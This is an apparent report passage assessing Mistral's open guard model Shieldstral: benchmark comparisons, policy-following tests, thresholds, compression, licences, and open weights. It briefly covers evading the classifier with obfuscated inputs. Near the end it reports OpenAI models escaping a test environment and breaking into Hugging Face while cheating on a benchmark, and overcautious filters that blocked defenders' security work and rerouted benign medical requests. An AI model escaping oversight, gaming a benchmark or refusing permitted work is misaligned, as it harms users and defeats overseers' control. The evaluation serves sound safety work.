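The labels also didn't fully match the policy. The annotators worked from Bluesky's short definitions and their own decisions on difficult cases. The models also received detailed rules, which the researchers had drafted with an AI model from the documentation of the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. Those rules list a woman wearing a sports bra with nothing over it under "sexual", so a model that followed them literally could flag gym photos that the annotators considered safe. But the general-purpose models received similar rules and raised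 far fewer false alarms, so this mismatch can't be the main reason either.

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that specialised safety models do not outperform general-purpose ones at platform moderation. This fairly summarises their results, but it doesn't show that safety training made Shieldstral worse. The general Mistral model they describe as Shieldstral's base appears to be Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. Shieldstral is actually based on the much smaller Ministral 3 3B.

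Social media posts also differ from the material Mistral built the model to check. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, reports that Mistral needed it to screen fine-tuning data and to check the inputs and outputs of the language models in its Vibe product.

### Conversations with chatbots

Ovalle and colleagues at Reflection, an AI company, tested Shieldstral on material much closer to this purpose. Their paper presents a competing open-weights model, Iris Content Guard, which has 28.7 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active for each token. Unlike Shieldstral, it learned a fixed policy in training and returns 14 scores at once, one for each category of harm.

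The benchmark has 3,195 user requests and 4,338 chatbot responses, all in English. The requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with two grey areas in between. Three language models voted on the label for each response. Every model tested except Qwen3Guard and Iris Content Guard received the 14-category policy in its prompt.

| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Safe requests flagged | Safe responses flagged |
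|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.4% | 73.9% | 29.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 76.5% | 67.9% | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 71.0% | 17.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 64.0% | 64.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Shieldstral flagged too much on Bluesky, but in this test it missed a lot. Judging by its F1 scores and false alarms, it caught about 70% of the harmful requests and 63% of the harmful responses.

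Shieldstral still ranks almost the same among the specialised models as it did in Mistral's tests. Averaged over requests and responses, Shieldstral scores 72.3% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B scores 72.2%, while the mean of Qwen3Guard's two readings is 70.1%. In Mistral's tests, Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard also tied, and Qwen3Guard was about a point behind. This is good support for Mistral's ranking, especially as it comes from a competitor.

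All three score more than ten points lower than they did in Mistral's tests. One reason is probably that the benchmark deliberately includes many borderline requests, which sound harmful but aren't, or sound harmless but are harmful.

Iris Content Guard's lead partly reflects its training, which included about 60,000 conversations labelled under the same policy. The general-purpose models are a fairer comparison because they received the policy only in the prompt. The three that Ovalle and colleagues tested scored 86% to 89% on requests and 79% to 81% on responses, so a model can apply this policy much better than Shieldstral did. They needed 2.6 to 7 times as much computation per item.

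Changing the threshold would not fix Shieldstral's weakness on requests. When false alarms were limited to 5% of safe requests, Shieldstral caught 40.4% of harmful ones, the lowest share of any model at its main setting. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B caught 66.1%. When the limit was 10%, Shieldstral still caught only 55.3%.

The order is reversed on responses, where Shieldstral caught 65.7% of violations at the 5% limit and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B caught 35.4%. Reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to remove a few false alarms also removes many real violations. Shieldstral's scores are more spread out, so its threshold can be adjusted more finely. Its advantage over the large general-purpose models mostly disappears at the 10% limit, where it caught 76.3% and the other three caught between 76.2% and 87.0%.

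### The same benchmarks under a different policy

Ovalle and colleagues also ran the models on ten public benchmark splits that Mistral had used. They used their own policy for every model and compared the models' verdicts with the benchmarks' original labels. The table shows seven of the ten splits, and its last row gives the averages for all ten.

| Split | Shieldstral, Mistral's test | Shieldstral, Iris policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, Mistral's test | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, Iris policy |
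|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest prompts | 88.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 73.2% |
| Aegis v2 prompts | 86.2% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench prompts | 99.4% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 71.8% |
| BeaverTails | 85.0% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 72.2% |
| XSTest | 93.5% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Aegis v2 responses | 87.2% | 85.0% | 75.2% | 62.9% |
| Average of all ten | 87.1% | 84.0% | 85.7% | 73.3% |

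Shieldstral scored within 2.2 points of Mistral's published figure on eight of the ten splits, so it is unlikely that Mistral inflated its results through a special set-up. With the original labels, Shieldstral also had the highest average of the seven models tested, including Iris Content Guard.

Shieldstral scored better than a policy-adaptive model should have. The Iris policy allows some things that the benchmarks label as harmful, so a model that follows it will contradict those labels and lose points. GPT-OSS-Safeguard lost at least 11 points on nine of the ten splits. Shieldstral's scores barely changed on most of them, which suggests that it was still applying the standards it learned in training.

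Ovalle and colleagues provide a way to check this. They had two of the general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, compare every label with the Iris policy, and removed the items where both models flagged the label as conflicting with it. On the remaining items, Shieldstral fell behind Iris Content Guard, averaging 87.4% on requests and 90.4% on responses, compared with 94.1% and 93.3%.

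Each model's scores before and after this filtering also allow an estimate of how it judged the removed items. In Aegis v2, these included 168 responses labeled "harmful" that both judges considered acceptable under the Iris policy. Shieldstral must have flagged between 78% and 86% of them for its F1 to change from 85.0% to 82.9%, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B can have flagged at most 18%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was not one of the judges, so its agreement with them makes it less likely that they misread the policy.

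Shieldstral took some account of the policy. It missed three HarmBench prompts in Mistral's test and 81 with the Iris policy. These counts can be calculated exactly from the F1 scores. Of the 100 prompts that the filter removed, Shieldstral flagged 29 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged three. Many of the 100 are probably requests for copyrighted text, which none of the Iris categories covers.

Shieldstral seems able to ignore a subject that the policy doesn't mention, but has more trouble when a policy changes which content within a subject is allowed. This fits its training, where the questions mostly differed by type of harm.

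The wording of the question may partly explain this result. Ovalle and colleagues report that Shieldstral generated one token per item, so they apparently asked one broad question covering all 14 categories. A question such as "Is this response unsafe?" could lead the model to apply a general notion of what is unsafe. Asking a narrower question for each category might have matched the policy more closely, but false alarms could have accumulated across the questions, as they did on Bluesky.

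### Removing the rule that a text violates

The rule-removal test by Li and colleagues checks more directly whether a guard follows its policy. DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. The test did not include Shieldstral, so this figure is not direct evidence about it.

In a second version of the test, Li and colleagues deleted the entire policy. The F1 of all three models they tested fell below 6%, because the models labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore needed a list of rules to flag much at all, but it often flagged text even when the list left out the rule that the text had broken. The list seems to have acted partly as a general cue to flag harmful text.

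A model can score well on this test by rarely flagging anything. Qwen3-4B without reasoning gave the correct "safe" verdict in 64% of cases after the deletion, but its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%, so it had probably missed many of the violations to begin with. The test should count only the examples that the model flagged before the deletion.

An operator could easily try this on Shieldstral. For a broad question, the operator would list several categories in the Instruct field, collect texts that violate exactly one of them, and then delete that category. The scores should drop below the threshold. For a specific question, the operator would keep the full policy in the Instruct field and ask about a category that the text does not violate. A high score would mean the other rules are influencing the answer, which might also have happened on Bluesky.

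### Policies with many layers

SafePyramid, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shows that long policies are hard even for the largest models. In one conversation, the founder of a start-up asks a chatbot how to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The simplest policy for this conversation has 17 rules, and the chatbot breaks six of them. A model gets full marks only if it names exactly those six.

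GPT-5.5, the best model overall, managed this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when it also used invented concepts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B managed 36.8%, 2.3% and 0.0%. When it judged one rule at a time, with only the relevant parts of the policy, its last two figures rose to 28.4% and 5.2%.

The mistakes were often simple. Models matched a keyword in a rule even when the chatbot was quoting someone or denying the statement. They also applied an exception because of one phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 very little with independent rules but a good deal with the harder policies. Zhang and colleagues did not test Shieldstral, but it might also do poorly on those policies because it can't reason before it answers.

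These results suggest that a test like the one on Bluesky might work better if Shieldstral received only the rules relevant to each question. The policy in that test had 177 rules, more than five times the average in SafePyramid's hardest policies, and Shieldstral received all of them with every question. For the question about rudeness, the Instruct field could contain just the definition of "rude" and its exceptions. This goes against Mistral's advice to keep the field constant across a product, so an operator should compare both versions on the same labelled posts.

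### Deliberate evasion

Mistral warns in the model card that "adversarial / obfuscated inputs", such as encoded text or transliterated text (one language written in the letters of another), can make Shieldstral less reliable. Very long documents can also cause problems. Mistral does not say there how much worse the model gets in any of these cases.

The outside tests offer little evidence of how well Shieldstral handles content written to fool it. It scored a strong 89.0% on WildGuardTest's prompts in the test by Ovalle and colleagues, and those prompts include jailbreaks, but they were written to fool a chatbot. Someone who knows that a platform uses Shieldstral can write specifically to fool the classifier and, because the weights are public, can test different versions privately first. An operator who expects this should not rely on a low Shieldstral score alone to clear content that could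 do serious harm.

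## What does it take to run and tune it?

Shieldstral fits on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and compressed versions run on a laptop or phone. Tuning it takes more effort than installing it, because the operator needs labelled examples of their own content to choose a sensible threshold.

### Memory

Mistral released the weights in BF16, which uses two bytes per number, so the 3.8 billion parameters take up about 7.6 GB. Metabaron6's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B GGUF* lists converted files totaling almost the same, with 6.87 GB for the language model and 0.85 GB for the vision encoder. An operator who checks only text can leave out the encoder.

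Much of the remaining space goes to working memory. As the model reads a request, each layer computes lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which later tokens use to look back at it. The server stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the request. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a paper on these caches, gives the amount to store:

numbers per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size

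Heads are the parallel units that look back, and the head size is the length of each list. *Ministral 3* (2026), the paper on Shieldstral's base model, reports 26 layers and 8 key-value heads. A head size of 128 fits the other published dimensions, because it brings the language model to 3.4 billion parameters, matching Mistral's figure. With that head size, the cache holds 2 × 26 × 8 × 128 = 53,248 numbers per token, or about 0.1 MB.

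| Contents of memory | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights, including the vision encoder | 7.7 GB |
| Cache for 1,000 tokens | 0.1 GB |
| Cache for 32,768 tokens | 3.5 GB |
| Cache for 262,144 tokens | 27.9 GB |

For a 32,768-token request, the weights and cache take up 11.2 GB, which leaves almost 5 GB for intermediate results. When requests are short, the server can use the spare memory to process dozens at once.

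### Long documents

Shieldstral's safety training used sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words, so there is little reason to trust its score for a whole book. In theory the model accepts 256,000 tokens, because its base model does. Mistral extended the base model's range with YaRN, a method that rescales the signals a model uses to track each token's position.

Mistral recommends staying within the training range, and its sample server command sets the limit at 32,768 tokens. Mistral says in its announcement that it is still working on "longer-document robustness". With an ordinary cache, the full 256,000 tokens wouldn't fit on a 16 GB card anyway.

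An operator can split a longer document into overlapping pieces and use the highest score. For example, four pieces of up to 30,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 2,000, cover a document of 100,000 tokens. The overlap helps catch a violation that falls across a cut. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm, so the operator should choose the threshold using documents split in the same way.

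### Ten policies and one document

Mistral advises asking one question per policy, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of policies. Servers can avoid some of it with a prefix cache, which stores the keys and values from the beginning of a request and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. Reusing them doesn't change the result, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

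In *Running Mistral's Shieldstral on CPU with .NET*, Rafael (2026) used this method for the fixed system message. It cut one test run on a four-core virtual machine from 11.6 seconds to 7.1 without changing the results.

The reuse stops at the first token that differs. Because the Query comes before the Document, the server has to process the whole document ten times to answer ten different questions about it.

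Suppose the system message and Instruct field take 80 tokens, each question takes 20, and the document takes 1,000. Listing ten categories in the Instruct field for one broad question adds 50 tokens.

| Method | Tokens to process |
|---|---|
| Ten questions, no prefix cache | 11,000 |
| Ten questions, with a prefix cache | 10,280 |
| Ten questions, if the document came before the question | 1,280 |
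| One broad question about ten listed categories | 1,150 |

The prefix cache saves less than 7%. In steady traffic, the server would also have cached the ten questions, since they repeat for every document, but the document alone would still account for 10,000 tokens. Running the ten requests at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Moving the document to the front would make caching very effective, but *Shieldstral* describes training only with the question first. An operator who reversed the order would need to check that the model was still accurate.

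The cache helps much more when the policy is long and the content is short. The Bluesky policy that Majumdar and colleagues used has about 3,000 words, perhaps 4,000 tokens, while a post might have 100 tokens. Once the policy is cached, the server processes only the post and any new question. This is a practical reason to follow Mistral's advice to keep the Instruct field the same across a product.

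Asking one broad question costs about a ninth as much as asking ten specific ones but may be less accurate. Mistral's guide demonstrates both methods, but on different messages, so the examples don't show how their accuracy compares.

The litert-community group tested a broad question on 100 safe and 100 unsafe texts from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. With a compressed version of the model, recall was about 96% and precision about 78%, so it flagged about 27 of the 100 safe texts. If an operator used such a question as a first filter and asked the ten specific questions only about flagged documents, the average document would take about 3,900 tokens instead of 10,280. If the filter flagged only 5% of documents, the average would be about 1,700.

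### Setting a threshold

Mistral's guide suggests a threshold of 0.3 for strict moderation and 0.7 for lenient. The child's request for a scary story, which scored 0.531, is flagged at 0.3 and at the default of 0.5, but not at 0.7. These thresholds are only illustrations, because the number of false alarms at 0.7 depends on the question and the content.

Ovalle and colleagues advise users of their classifier to treat 0.5 as a starting point and choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. The same advice suits Shieldstral because its published test results don't show that its scores are calibrated. For each question, the operator scores the sample and counts the hits and false alarms at several thresholds.

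The table illustrates this for one question, using invented results from 100 violations and 500 harmless messages. The last column assumes that 1% of real traffic violates the rule.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.4% | 60% |

The row for 0.5 looks good until the last column. Among 10,000 messages, 100 are violations, and the model catches 88 of them. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless messages, which is 495 false alarms. Only 88 of the 583 flagged messages, or 15%, are violations. In general,

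precision = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of violations in the traffic, R is recall, and f is the share of harmless messages that the model flags.

When violations are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does. If the model caught all 100 violations with the same number of false alarms, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 26%.

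The labelled sample doesn't need the same share of violations as real traffic, because the operator measures R and f separately and puts the real share into the formula. Random traffic contains only about ten violations per 1,000 messages, so the operator can use it for harmless messages and find violations in user reports and past moderation decisions. But these sources leave out violations that nobody noticed, so real recall is probably lower than recall on the sample.

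Choosing a strict threshold requires a large sample of harmless messages. The 0.4% in the last row is two messages out of 500, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%. Precision at that threshold could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 93%, even if the recall figure were exact. The operator should set aside part of the sample to check the chosen threshold, because a threshold that looks best on one set of messages often does slightly worse on the next.

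### A threshold for each policy

A single threshold is unlikely to work well for every policy, because some mistakes are more serious than others. A forum might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a suicide threat, but very few to catch a mild insult. The same score may also mean different things for different questions.

False alarms also add up across policies, as they probably did on Bluesky. If an operator checks messages against ten policies and wants to wrongly flag only 5% of harmless messages in total, each policy can wrongly flag about 0.5%, or somewhat more if some of the same messages are flagged under several policies. The operator can allot most of the 5% to the policies that matter most.

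The wording of a request can affect its score, so it makes sense to settle the wording first. Mistral's guide gives "How can I hurt someone without being caught?" a score of 0.986. Rafael got 0.997 for the same question with four fewer words in the Instruct field. That difference corresponds to a change of about 1.7 in the margin between "yes" and "no", which would lift a score of 0.50 to 0.84. Rafael's test also used different software and a compressed model, so the wording may not be the main cause.

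Ponak reports that in tests by ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones. Ponak gives no figures, and the false alarms on Bluesky suggest that adding detail doesn't always help.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can use two thresholds instead of one, blocking content above the higher one, allowing content below the lower one, and sending everything in between to human reviewers. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the invented example, 10,000 messages would divide as follows:

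| Score | Action | Violations | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Block | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Human review | 28 | 455 |
| Below 0.5 | Allow | 12 | 9,405 |

At 30 seconds per message, the 483 reviews would take about four hours. Raising the lower threshold to 0.7 would cut this to 177 reviews, or an hour and a half, but let nine more violations through. The operator can set the thresholds to fit the time reviewers have.

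Automatic blocking would still stop 40 harmless messages, so users need a way to appeal. The operator could also limit automatic blocking to policies where a mistaken block does little harm.

ROOST's tools already support this kind of set-up. According to Ponak, Shieldstral's scores can feed review queues in Coop, ROOST's review console, and its yes-or-no decisions can trigger automatic actions in Osprey, ROOST's rules engine.

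### Connecting it to a chatbot

*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) builds a small demonstration service called BoundaryDesk with Quarkus, a Java framework. The service has one chatbot with two entry points, one for public customer support and one for security researchers inside a company. Shieldstral checks each request before it reaches the chatbot, then checks the chatbot's answer.

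Each entrance has its own policy. Eisele's example for the researchers is a request to plan a simulated attack in an isolated training lab, using credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many accounts). The Instruct field describes the users as authorised engineers in a controlled lab, which wouldn't apply to customer support.

Eisele keeps the policies and thresholds in the configuration, so an operator can change them without rewriting the program. A separate interface exposes the raw scores, which helps with choosing thresholds. BoundaryDesk comes with a small set of test cases for the real model and other tests that run without a graphics card. These features make it a useful pattern to copy, but so few test cases can't establish how accurate Shieldstral would be in a real support service.

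Operators also have to set whether the chatbot blocks every message when Shieldstral is unavailable, which shuts the chatbot down, or lets every message through unchecked. Blocking is probably better for a children's service, while an internal tool with trusted users might let messages through.

### What compression changes

Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The software rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 values at eight bits, or 16 at four bits, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. Metabaron6's 8-bit file for the language model is 3.65 GB, and the recommended 4-bit file is 2.15 GB.

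Rounding shifts the scores slightly, which can change a borderline verdict. Two small trials measured how often this happened. The litert-community group used the 200 texts described above and 100 images from a public moderation dataset. A developer who publishes as sahilchachra tested seven cases on versions for Apple computers.

| Trial | Test cases | Compression | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
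| litert-community | 200 texts | 8-bit | 3 on a graphics chip, 5 on an ordinary processor |
| litert-community | 200 texts | 4-bit | 5 on a graphics chip, 4 on an ordinary processor |
| litert-community | 100 images | 4-bit, with an 8-bit vision encoder | 3 |
| sahilchachra | 7 texts and images | 8-bit | 0 |
| sahilchachra | 7 texts and images | 4-bit | 1 |

The litert-community group compared its text results with a 32-bit version of the model. Mistral's 16-bit format changed two of the 200 verdicts, and the compressed versions changed only one to three more. Every changed verdict had an original score between about 0.33 and 0.67. F1 stayed between 85.0% and 86.2% across all versions, a range too small to be meaningful with 200 texts.

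In sahilchachra's trial, the verdict that changed was on whether a photo showed an outdoor landscape. The score fell from 0.59 to 0.50, just missing the threshold. The developer recommends the 8-bit version for decisions near 0.5. It needs about 5.7 GB of memory at peak, compared with 4.0 GB for the 4-bit version.

The original model clearly got one of the same seven cases wrong, and probably a second. It gave a score of 0.93 when asked whether a remark about being ready to "kill for a coffee" was a genuine threat, and 0.01 when asked whether "watch your back around here" was a veiled one. Both compressed versions gave the same verdicts, so the model's own accuracy is a more worrying problem here than compression. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would fix neither case.

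The effect of compression may depend on the language. Montevive's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B ONNX* describes a 4-bit version that runs in a web browser and compares it with the original on 450 prompts from XSTest. F1 fell by 0.3 points in Catalan, 1.1 in English and 3.3 in Basque. Montevive attributes the larger drop in Basque to more scores lying near the threshold, where a little noise can change the verdict.

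That makes sense, but the Catalan loss could come from a single prompt and the Basque loss from fewer than ten, so the tenfold difference is very uncertain. The original model's F1 in Basque was only 40.2%, which is a much bigger problem than compression. Mistral lists neither Basque nor Catalan as a supported language, yet the model scored 83.6% in Catalan. An operator who needs an unlisted language should therefore test the model in that language.

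### Speed on phones and ordinary processors

Metabaron6 measured how fast the model writes at different levels of compression. On a graphics card, speed rose from 101 tokens per second with the 16-bit version to 187 with the recommended 4-bit one. On an ordinary processor, it rose from 8 to 22. These figures are a poor guide to moderation speed, because Shieldstral writes only one token and spends nearly all its time reading the request.

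The litert-community group measured the time to a verdict on an iPhone 17 Pro. A 95-token request took 2.8 seconds the first time and about 1.8 seconds after that. At the faster rate, one question about a 1,000-token document would take about 20 seconds, and ten questions would take more than three minutes.

On this version, computing a score takes twice as long as getting a plain verdict, because the software processes the request once for "yes" and once for "no". An operator who needs only a verdict at the 0.5 threshold can skip the score, but using a different threshold or sending a range of scores to human review requires it.

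Images take even longer, at 10 to 12 seconds each, and the phone software returns a verdict for them but no score. It also stretches every image to a square, which distorts most photos. On the 100 test images, stretching lowered the original model's F1 by 8.5 points, while padding the images with black borders instead lowered it by only 3.0. Both figures are rough because there were so few images, but the borders are easy to add.

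Rafael's version runs on an ordinary processor inside the operator's application and handles only text. A verdict takes a few seconds on a small machine, so Rafael recommends it for background checks and batches of stored content rather than live chat. His version also suits companies whose systems have no outside network access, since the content can stay on the machine.

Operators should test the labelled sample on the exact version they plan to use and the hardware that will run it. The litert-community group found that switching from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor changed the scores more than switching from 8 bits to 4. Agreement with the original model stayed at 97.5% or higher at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold such as 0.9 may not work the same way after such a switch.

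## What does releasing the weights change for content moderation?

Mistral published Shieldstral's weights under a licence that lets operators compress the model, retrain it and run it on their own hardware. This gives operators control over the rules and the content they check. It also means Mistral gives up control over who uses the model and for what. Outsiders can test the model freely, but Mistral has published too little for them to rebuild it.

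### What is open and what isn't

| Part | Public? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Sample code for running the model | Yes |
| Training method | Mostly, but without settings such as the LoRA rank |
| Prompts for generating training and test texts | Yes |
| Training data | No, not even the names of the public datasets |
| Training code | No |
| Categories in the test of unfamiliar rules | Yes, all 90 |
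| Questions and texts in that test | Only a few examples |

The gaps matter most for the test of unfamiliar rules. *Shieldstral* gives the questions for only one category, Physical Violence, so nobody outside Mistral can check the F1 of 91.3%. A researcher could build a similar test from the published prompts, but its texts would be different, so a lower score might only mean the new test was harder.

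There are good reasons to withhold the texts, but those reasons don't apply to the 90 questions or the names of the datasets. The texts are harmful by design, and one test category is child sexual abuse material. Some of the public datasets may also have terms that limit redistribution.

NVIDIA discloses more about Nemotron 3.5. In its model card, NVIDIA names the main training datasets, links to one of them, and gives the LoRA rank (16) and the number of passes through the data (five), but it withholds some of the data.

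### What the licences allow

Under Apache 2.0, anyone can use, change, share or sell the model without paying Mistral. People who pass on copies must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed, but they don't have to publish their changes. The licence also covers Mistral's patents on the work, and Mistral can't later withdraw the permission to copy it. Mistral adds only one condition in the model card, that users must not infringe other people's rights. Outside developers have already shared converted versions under the same licence, including *Shieldstral-1.0-3B — Apple Core AI* for Apple devices.

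The main rivals come with different terms:

- Qwen3Guard also has an Apache 2.0 licence.
- GPT-OSS-Safeguard combines Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).
- Nemotron 3.5 has a licence called OpenMDW-1.1, and users must also follow Google's terms and list of prohibited uses for Gemma, the model it is built on.
- Llama Guard 4 has Meta's own Llama 4 Community License, which is much more restrictive.

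To download Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, people have to give their legal name, date of birth and organisation. The licence, included in full on the model's page, requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama". A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they then have to delete the model.

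European companies face a bigger obstacle, because Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to people living in the European Union or companies based there, according to its use policy, as reproduced by AboutCode. This exclusion appears to cover Llama Guard 4, which accepts images as well as text, although Europeans can still use other companies' products that contain it. The Decoder reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act. For a European company that wants to moderate images, the licence could matter more than any difference in accuracy.

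### From fixed categories to written rules

Mistral entered content moderation in November 2024 with a hosted service that customers could use but not download. The service ran on a further-trained version of Ministral 8B, according to Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024). Mistral already used it to moderate its chatbot, Le Chat. The company told customers they could tailor the service to their own safety standards, but they had to work with its nine categories.

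The current version of Mistral's moderation service has eleven categories, including a new one for jailbreaks. Customers can set a threshold for each category, or switch it off, in the same request they send to a Mistral chatbot. Mistral calls this feature "custom guardrails", although the categories themselves are fixed. Shieldstral dropped the fixed categories, and according to Channel Insider, it is also Mistral's first moderation model with open weights.

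Open weights also let an operator decide when to update. Mistral now tells customers of the hosted service to move from the 2024 model to its replacement, and warns that future improvements could force them to recalibrate their thresholds. A downloaded copy of Shieldstral doesn't change until the operator replaces it. But it also doesn't improve, so the operator has to notice when users invent new slurs or ways of hiding a threat.

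Mistral has not made Shieldstral a standard part of its other products, as far as its public documents show. In October 2026, Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Mistral discusses moderation in the announcement's introduction and cybersecurity section but recommends no guard model in either. The main sign that Mistral uses Shieldstral internally is Ponak's report, mentioned earlier, about the Vibe product.

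### What Mistral gains

Mistral doesn't charge for Shieldstral, but it uses the announcement to promote Forge, its platform for training and evaluating custom models. Mistral says that it built Shieldstral entirely on Forge, and that Forge handled the computing infrastructure so the team could concentrate on the data. An operator whose rules Shieldstral handles badly would be an obvious customer for a custom version. Mistral doesn't compare Forge with other training platforms, so Shieldstral's results are not evidence that Forge is better than its competitors.

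A free guard model also supports Mistral's wider pitch of "sovereign AI", meaning that customers control the systems they depend on. In *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, Nolan (2026) reports that this pitch became more appealing after the US government cut off access to a leading American model, although Mistral still relies on American technology. A company that runs Mistral's open models on its own servers needs a way to moderate them, and Shieldstral lets it do so without another supplier.

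### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Mistral describes itself as "an inaugural member" of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026. The members want to develop open tools to protect software and AI agents. They also want governments to treat open models as useful for defence and to avoid broad restrictions on them.

On the day the Open Secure AI Alliance launched, the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) listed 37 partners, and Mistral was not among them. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* names Mistral as a founding participant, and NVIDIA's own list, which has since grown to more than 100 organisations, also includes it. Either Mistral joined within days, or it was already a member and was left off the early list. Membership is not evidence of Shieldstral's quality, and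 NVIDIA's founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, does not mention the classifier.

The founders' main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

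The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

This is good evidence that a provider's filters can block legitimate security work. Mistral makes a similar point when it promotes Mistral Large 4. It reports that the model scored 82% on a test that requires reproducing and then fixing a real software flaw, while several closed models scored near zero because they refused the task.

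But the incident is only indirect evidence for open guard models. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and running Shieldstral would not have removed Anthropic's filters. Hugging Face also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends having a model ready to run locally before an attack, a narrower conclusion than the alliance's case against restrictions.

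Companies on both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that NVIDIA sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from models that only they can run. Business interests don't predict everyone's position, though, since OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models.

### False alarms in Claude Fable 5

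Complaints about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are a more direct argument for letting operators write the rules. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests on sensitive subjects and sends those requests to a weaker model. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found 8% to 9% of its tasks were rerouted this way. A medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear", and other users said the system had treated MRI scan analysis as bioterrorism.

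A hospital with its own guard model could write a rule that allows nuclear medicine. But the evidence of false alarms is fairly thin. The 8% to 9% figure includes any requests that Anthropic was right to reroute, and the other reports are individual complaints.

Anthropic also made the filter broad on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because someone might use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, created new training data and retrained it. On 7 August, it announced that the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests in its tests.

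With Shieldstral, an operator could try a new rule within minutes, although the tests described earlier suggest that the model may not follow a detailed list of exceptions. Letting the operator choose the rule also doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. Anthropic, for example, operates Fable 5 and chose a broad rule for it.

The two kinds of filter also protect different people. Anthropic's filter is meant to protect the public from a few of Fable 5's users, so it would be useless if those users could rewrite it. A children's homework service wants to protect its own users, so it has good reason to write an accurate rule. The complaints about Fable 5 therefore support custom rules for ordinary moderation, but not for keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it.

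### Privacy and outside checks

Privacy is the clearest benefit of running a guard model locally, because an operator can check medical messages or private chats without sending them to another company. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a similar concern led some evaluators not to run their own test prompts on Fable 5, because Anthropic would store prompts and outputs for 30 days.

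The benefit is much smaller if the chatbot itself runs on another company's servers, since the messages go there anyway. An operator that runs everything on its own servers also has to secure them, which can be difficult even for a technology company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

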